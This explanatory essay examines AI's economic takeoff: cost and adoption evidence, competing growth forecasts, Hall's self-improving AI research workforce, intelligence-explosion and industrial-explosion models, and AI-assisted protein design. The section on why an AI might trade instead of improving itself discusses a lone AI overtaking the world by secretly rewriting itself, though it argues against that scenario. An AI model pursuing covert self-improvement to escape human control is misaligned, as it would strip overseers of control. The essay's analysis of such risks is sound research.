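Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. An AI agent can attempt it for $20, the client spends $100 of staff time checking the result, and if it isn't good enough the client hires the freelancer after all. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first costs an average of $705 a project. At 41.3%, it costs $472, a saving of more than a fifth. But if checking costs $300, the average is $672 even at the higher rate, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper.

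By these figures, AI took about a year to become worth using for work that is easy to check, and clients may not have caught up yet. The index also covers only remote projects that an agent can do alone from written instructions, whereas much of people's work involves dealing with colleagues and customers along the way.

Falling prices raise a similar problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

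This is the price of a fixed level of performance, but most buyers move to better models that cost more to run, so their bills don't fall 13-fold. The model may also be a small part of the cost of using AI, compared with staff time, checking and new software. Coal was a similarly small part of a factory's costs when electric motors began to reduce its use. Cheaper AI will matter more to the economy as firms find more uses for it. The doubling of Google Cloud's revenue suggests that total spending is rising even as prices fall.

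### Three views of the next few years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to determine how fast the economy changes, because people and organisations are slow to change their habits and have good reason to be cautious in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. They give little weight to benchmarks because the tasks tested can differ from real work, as bar-exam questions differ from a lawyer's daily work.

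Executives spend 1.5 hours a week using AI, which fits this view well. Anthropic is a harder case, because Claude already writes most of the company's code. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Anthropic knows its own product better than any customer does, and that programmers can test code before anyone relies on it.

Other economists expect AI to have a small effect even after firms adopt it. Daron Acemoglu's calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best known, and it needs only three numbers. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. In ten years, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving on each would be about 14% of its cost:

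$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.14 \approx 0.0066$$

(These inputs are rounded.) AI would therefore raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The annual figure is about a seventh of what executives expect for their own firms.

The method is sound for small improvements, so the disagreement is mostly about the numbers put into it. Acemoglu took them from studies of AI from about 2023. If AI could affect 40% of tasks and firms found it profitable to automate 60% of those, the same calculation would give about 3.4% over the decade, or a third of a percentage point a year. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

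The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds a reason why even a huge improvement in one task might not raise output much. In its example, an economy produces only essays and buildings. Suppose people want one of each, and each takes an hour. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the pair takes 1.01 hours instead of two, so output almost doubles. Speeding up writing another million times would add almost nothing, because construction, now the bottleneck, would still take an hour.

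The essay also points out that growth in output per person has never stayed above 3% a year in the world's leading economies, whatever people invented. Its evidence on self-driving cars, which dates from 2023, looks weaker now. It quotes a claim that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to build AI drivers, and notes that all 27 predictions that had come due were wrong. Waymo now gives more than 350,000 rides a week in California alone. But the argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on those examples, and Waymo's tiny share of the state's traffic arguably supports it.

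The third group expects very fast growth once AI can replace most labour. A country cannot quickly double its number of workers, but it can double its number of machines, and machines that did the work of people could build more of themselves. The Gradient's bottleneck would then disappear, because AI and robots would do the construction too. On this view, growth would change little until the last important bottlenecks are gone, so today's calm statistics are not evidence against it, and it is hard to test in the meantime. Some eminent economists take the possibility of an upheaval seriously, and in July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation, though this doesn't commit them to a forecast.

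| View | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Gains appear first in firms that have redesigned their work, and dangerous or regulated work lags behind even when models test well | Hospitals, courts and banks hand over whole jobs within a few years of a model being able to do them |
| Modest gains | Even firms that redesign their work gain little, and AI adds less than 0.1 points a year nationally | AI adds several tenths of a point a year across many industries |
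| Very fast growth | Once AI can do most labour, including physical work, growth rises far above 3% and capital's share climbs faster than before | AI and robots can do most jobs cheaply, but growth stays normal for years |

The first two views will probably be the easiest to tell apart, because they disagree about firms that have already reorganised, which researchers could study now. The third depends on when AI will be able to do most jobs. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

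Those dates are late partly because AI has to win in every such occupation, so the dates depend on the hardest one. Economic takeoff by the productivity test requires far less. If AI adds only the half a point a year that executives expect, it will pass that test about two decades before the panel expects its milestone. The panel also answered before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and before an AI agent could complete 41% of freelance projects, so a new poll might well give earlier dates.

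## Could AI shorten the gap between the two takeoffs?

AI could probably shorten the gap by years for a technology held up by design or software, but by far less for one that has to wait for clinical trials, new factories or legal permission. Faster invention alone wouldn't shorten the gap. Suppose that without AI, a technology would become workable in 2040 and widespread in 2065. If AI brings both dates forward by ten years, people benefit sooner, but the gap is still 25 years. If AI brings only the first date forward, the gap grows to 35 years.

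### Hall's 5 billion researchers

Hall's own calculation is about the speed of research. Some people feared that an AI could make itself vastly more intelligent overnight, and Hall wanted to know how quickly it could improve. He presented the calculation at a 2008 conference on AGI and repeated it in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*.

He starts by estimating how many people study intelligence. He estimates that 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1% of those work in fields related to cognitive science, which gives about 30,000 people. He assumes they make progress at the rate of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip and, loosely, of the computing power a dollar buys. If each person contributes 0.00002 a year, the total is 0.6 a year.

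Hall then imagines that these researchers build an AI that can do their job, make 30,000 copies of it and resign, leaving their salaries to pay for its computers. Computers get cheaper, so the same money runs more copies. The AIs' research also makes their own software more efficient, which Hall assumes happens about as fast as hardware improves. The growth rate therefore doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, and the workforce after *t* years, counted in human equivalents, is

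$$N(t) = 30{,}000 \times e^{1.2t}$$

This workforce is 3.3 times as large after one year and 11 times as large after two. After ten years it reaches about 4.9 billion, which Hall rounds to 5 billion. The increase is about 230% a year, although Hall writes "approximately 300%", perhaps confusing growth *to* 3.3 times the original size with growth *by* that much.

The ten-year total depends heavily on how you interpret Moore's Law. Growth of 60% a year, compounded annually, doubles computing power about every 18 months, but a continuous growth rate of 0.6 per year doubles it about every 14 months. If hardware and software both double every 18 months, the workforce reaches only about 310 million.

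Hall calls his growth rate an upper bound. Most technologies improve along an S-curve, so progress slows unless someone finds a new approach, which takes time. Processors, memory, disks and communications also improve at different speeds, and the slowest holds back the rest. Nobody expects a whole scientific field to give up its jobs so that the money for salaries can be spent on machines.

But the calculation leaves out the faster software progress that a growing AI workforce could make. The workforce grows about 160,000-fold, yet the AIs never improve their software any faster than the first 30,000 did. If every researcher contributed 0.00002 a year, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Even if hardware stayed on its old trend, the formula would then give an infinite number of AI researchers after about 14 months. This absurd result shows that Hall must be assuming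 that research gets much harder as it advances.

### How much harder does research get?

A standard economic model makes this assumption explicit. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *N* the number of researchers, human or AI. The growth rate of software is

$$g = c\,\frac{N^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the AIs' efficiency doubles the number that can run, so *N* grows in proportion to *S*. Growth from self-improvement then speeds up if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

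Researchers can estimate *r* from history, usually by comparing the growth rate of software quality with that of the research effort behind it (Epoch AI, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). If software quality doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, *r* would be 2.

In Hall's scenario, research effort grows at 1.2 a year and software grows at a steady 0.6, so *r* is one half. If *r* were higher, his upper bound would no longer hold. With hardware still growing at 0.6, software growth would settle at 1.8 a year if *r* were 0.75, and would never settle if *r* were 1 or more.

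Even if *r* is high, a runaway could develop slowly, because researchers working in parallel may get in each other's way or duplicate work. Suppose software initially doubles every year, the stock of computers is fixed and *r* is 2. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, the model's growth becomes infinite in just under three years. If it speeds up research by only about a third, that takes more than seven years. Real growth can't become infinite, so these times are useful only for comparison.

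Counting researchers in human equivalents has another weakness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper finds this implausible. It separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research AI gets done with a given amount of computing power. Hall's AIs can do every research task on the first day and after that only become cheaper and more numerous. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents match Hall's starting number but, unlike his AIs, still work under human direction.

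*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another limit, which adding researchers cannot remove alone. An improvement speeds up the next round of research only once developers have built it into a working system, so when research is very fast, the length of this development cycle sets the pace. If training and testing a new model takes three months, a thousand good ideas from the first week cannot speed up research until the model is ready.

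### Why an AI might do better to trade

Hall used his figures to argue against the idea that one AI could overtake the world by quietly rewriting itself. A single human-level AI would improve itself by about 0.002% a year, while the computers on sale improved by about 60%. It would improve much faster by working as an accountant and spending its wages on new hardware. This would be true even if 300 researchers could do the work of Hall's 30,000, since each would contribute only 0.2% a year.

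It wouldn't help the AI to wait until it was good enough to work alone, because chipmakers would also use AI as it improved, and their products would improve faster. Hall concluded that an AI working alone would fall steadily further behind the market.

Hall's argument works well for hardware, because AI companies sell access to their models and spend much of the money on chips that other companies make. It works less well for the most advanced software, because a company that invents a better training method can keep it secret. A company running tens of thousands of agents is also a much larger research organisation than Hall's single AI. But *Recursive Criticality* gives his view some support, because it finds that shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

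Hall also expected diminishing returns from AI and nanotechnology, because people use a new resource for the most valuable jobs first. In Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff*, he recalls that a text editor on a 1980 microcomputer gave him at least a tenth of the value of his current one, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing. The first instructions let him type words on a screen, while the billionth ones animated the highlights on a button.

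If AI researchers had the same diminishing returns as text-editing software, having 160,000 times as many of them would be only about 11 times as valuable. But Hall chose text editing as an extreme example, and said scientific simulation can still use every bit of extra computing power. He expected AI and nanotechnology to spread at about the pace of the computer revolution, with "the really weird stuff" arriving after the middle of the century.

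### From software to factories

Some people think automating AI research would be enough to transform everything else. A 2025 talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, opens with a passage that makes this case. According to the passage, robotics may take longer and society may slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automated researchers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks".

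*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of full automation and finds that automating production would greatly raise growth even if research stayed as it was. As with autogeny, output would then depend on how many copies each machine could make in a year. Automating research alone might or might not speed up growth, depending on how well researchers can work in parallel and whether something else holds the research back.

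Natural resources reduce the effect of automated production but don't cancel it. In the version of their model with a fixed supply of land, growth settles at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of technology and *α* is the share of income that goes to things people can accumulate, such as machines. Today that share is about a third, so technology growth of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced workers and land took the remaining 5%, the same technology growth would produce growth of 20%.

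*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research and output in one model. Research in one industry can make research in another more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

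In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning it heads to infinity at a finite date. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. That is a major assumption, because much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI can take over physical and regulated work. The six years also start only once software research is fully automated, which nobody has done yet.

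Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe the physical side in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect industry to accelerate after AI research does, and more slowly at first. Developers can copy a trained model millions of times at once, whereas a company with a perfect robot would need years to make millions of them. There is also much less data on physical work than on office work. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages:

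1. **AI directs human workers.** Workers carry phones that let AI watch what they do and advise them. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better management triples output, and office workers who switch to manual jobs double the workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which the note rounds to a one-time gain of about tenfold.
2. **Robots build robots.** No single robot has to copy itself. A group of factories only has to make all the machines that the group needs.
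3. **Nanotechnology takes over.** Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do, so engineers have a reason to keep making them smaller.

The tenfold gain looks optimistic because it depends on an average firm being able to match the best firms if it were managed as well, but some of the best firms have better products, locations or equipment. Ten times the output would also need far more materials and energy, however well people worked.

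For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double in number. A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the speed of an average worker, it could do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But builders couldn't put up the factories for the next generation in a few weeks, at least not cheaply, so the estimated doubling time rises from five months to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management lower it to about a year.

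The main text of the note settles on about a year, while an appendix concludes "a few years". The difference matters a great deal. The note expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough to double the growth rate. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting from 100,000 robots. If the first doubling takes one year, there are more than 3 billion robots in under six years. If the first takes three years, reaching that number takes more than 17. (The world's robots last took six years to double.)

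The part in shortest supply, such as motors, would limit growth, as in any self-copying system. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this problem but don't include it in their numbers.

### What would a particular invention require?

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published by Epoch AI in July 2026, argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects that superhuman AIs would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Checking a claim like that requires knowing what work those inventions would involve.

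Epoch AI suggests defining one technology precisely, assuming how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. For example, if a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build a nanofactory in a few years, cleverer ones could too. If they couldn't, people would at least know which step held them up. The only public example Epoch AI could find is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system. Binder estimates that, with plenty of robot labour, the amount of equipment could double in weeks.

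People have sometimes worked out the engineering side of a technology long before anyone built it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television around the world, about 19 years before the first such satellite was working.

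As Epoch AI admits, these examples are selected, and the record would look worse with the failures included. This kind of foresight is also limited. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke each showed that a technology was possible and roughly how it would work, but neither could calculate when it would arrive. Clarke's satellites needed large rockets, which governments developed mainly as weapons. A modern forecast of this kind would have to include similar dependencies, such as who would pay for the factories and what else those factories could make.

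Nanotechnology would suit this exercise because CBN Nano Technologies now has measured success rates for real operations. An analyst could list the kinds of atom its tools still need to place and the experiments each would require, then ask which of those experiments AI could skip. The answer would probably depend more on how many scanning microscopes the AI could run at once than on how clever it was.

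### Which delays could AI remove?

AI should help most with delays caused by the time it takes to think, write or design. It can do less about delays caused by waiting for something physical to happen or for other people to agree.

| Cause of delay | What AI could speed up | What could still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions work badly | Design, simulation and software | Finding faults that appear only in use |
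| Work needs reorganising | Plans, training materials and new software | Changing habits and responsibilities |
| Experiments are slow | Choosing, running and interpreting them | Waiting for patients, cells or materials |
| Old plant still works | Cheaper construction, if robots can do it | Building the new plant and its power supply |
| The law forbids it | Collecting evidence and drafting rules | Consultation, votes and court cases |
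| Buyers don't trust it | Checking work and finding errors | Building a safety record |

Suppose a technology would take 30 years to go from workable to widespread, with 10 years spent on design and software and 20 on everything else. If AI did the design and software work a hundred times faster, the gap would still be just over 20 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's Law, and Hall applied it to the singularity. To halve the gap, AI would have to save at least five years of the other work too.

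AI may be able to shorten the gap in the laboratory. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes how the model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 experiments, the production cost had fallen by 40%, to $422 a gram, according to R&D World.

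They chose a convenient protein, one that glows green, so the robots could quickly measure how much of it each experiment had produced. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is normally a "hard-hard problem", meaning that the answer is difficult both to find and to check. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise says that AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology requires laboratory work.

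Experiments in medicine are much slower. It takes five years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. Choosing better drugs to test would still help. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass such trials from one in ten to one in five, a company would need half as many trials for each success, but the successful trial would take just as long.

Robots could reduce the delay caused by old factories by making construction cheaper. In the earlier example of electrification, the owner kept the steam-driven factory because an electric one would save $20,000 a year in running costs, but paying for its construction would cost $30,000 a year. If robots cut that construction cost below $20,000 a year, the owner would gain by replacing the old factory at once. That could remove one of the longest delays in the history of electric motors. But robots would first have to become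 good at construction, which would need its own takeoff.

Legal delays are harder to forecast because they depend on what people want. AI might have helped engineers design a quieter supersonic airliner sooner, but officials would still have had to decide how much noise was acceptable over land. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers nine objections to explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but leaves open how strictly governments will regulate AI. A government that feared falling behind a rival might approve new technologies faster.

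It takes time to trust a technology when the evidence for its safety is a lack of accidents. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that robot cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles to show it. At the rate Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, that would take more than two years. A larger fleet could do it sooner, but a major software change might restart the count. Rapid improvement in AI could therefore make a long safety record harder to build, unless regulators learned to trust a company's testing methods as well as its record on the road.

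These differences may help explain why economists disagree so much. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% a year. An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. Economists who expect physical and legal delays to stay as they are will find the second forecast hard to believe, while those who expect AI to remove them one after another may find the first too cautious.

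### AI and nanotechnology

Hall expected AI to help design nanotechnology, and nanotechnology to supply better hardware for AI. He also thought nanotechnology was "implied by Moore's Law itself" within a few years, since chipmakers would have to keep shrinking their components. If each technology helped the other, both might go from workable to widespread faster than either could alone.

Protein design is the best current test of the first half of this idea. The 2007 nanotechnology roadmap proposed using proteins as building blocks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work.

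In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets. Specialised models then filled in the amino acid sequences and picked which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with a 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of designs.

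oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successful designs for one target and only one for another. GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound their target. In a computer test of building a protein around a required feature, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody had yet checked those designs in a laboratory.

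AI can also do some of the skilled work around the design. A protein-design project needs someone who understands the target and can operate a changing collection of specialised programs, often for days. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, put this knowledge into one set of instructions to test how much of the job an AI agent could do. If agents can do most of it, small laboratories could start projects that now require a team of specialists.

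This supports Hall's expectation that AI would help to design molecular parts. It is much weaker evidence about molecular manufacturing, because a protein that sticks to a target isn't a machine, let alone one that builds other machines. Even to be used as a medicine, the protein would need further tests of its stability, effect and safety, and most of those tests are slow.

The second half of Hall's loop, in which nanotechnology helps AI, has hardly begun. For now, AI can help nanotechnology much more than the reverse. AI depends on chips with nanoscale features, but chipmakers produce them with methods that owe little to molecular manufacturing. Nobody has used molecular tools to build a computer that runs AI.

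The next useful step may be a small one, such as having an AI system propose thousands of changes like CBN's swap of germanium for carbon and simulate them before the team makes any of the new molecules. If its suggestions worked more often than the team's own, AI would be speeding up the part of nanotechnology that Hall cared about most.
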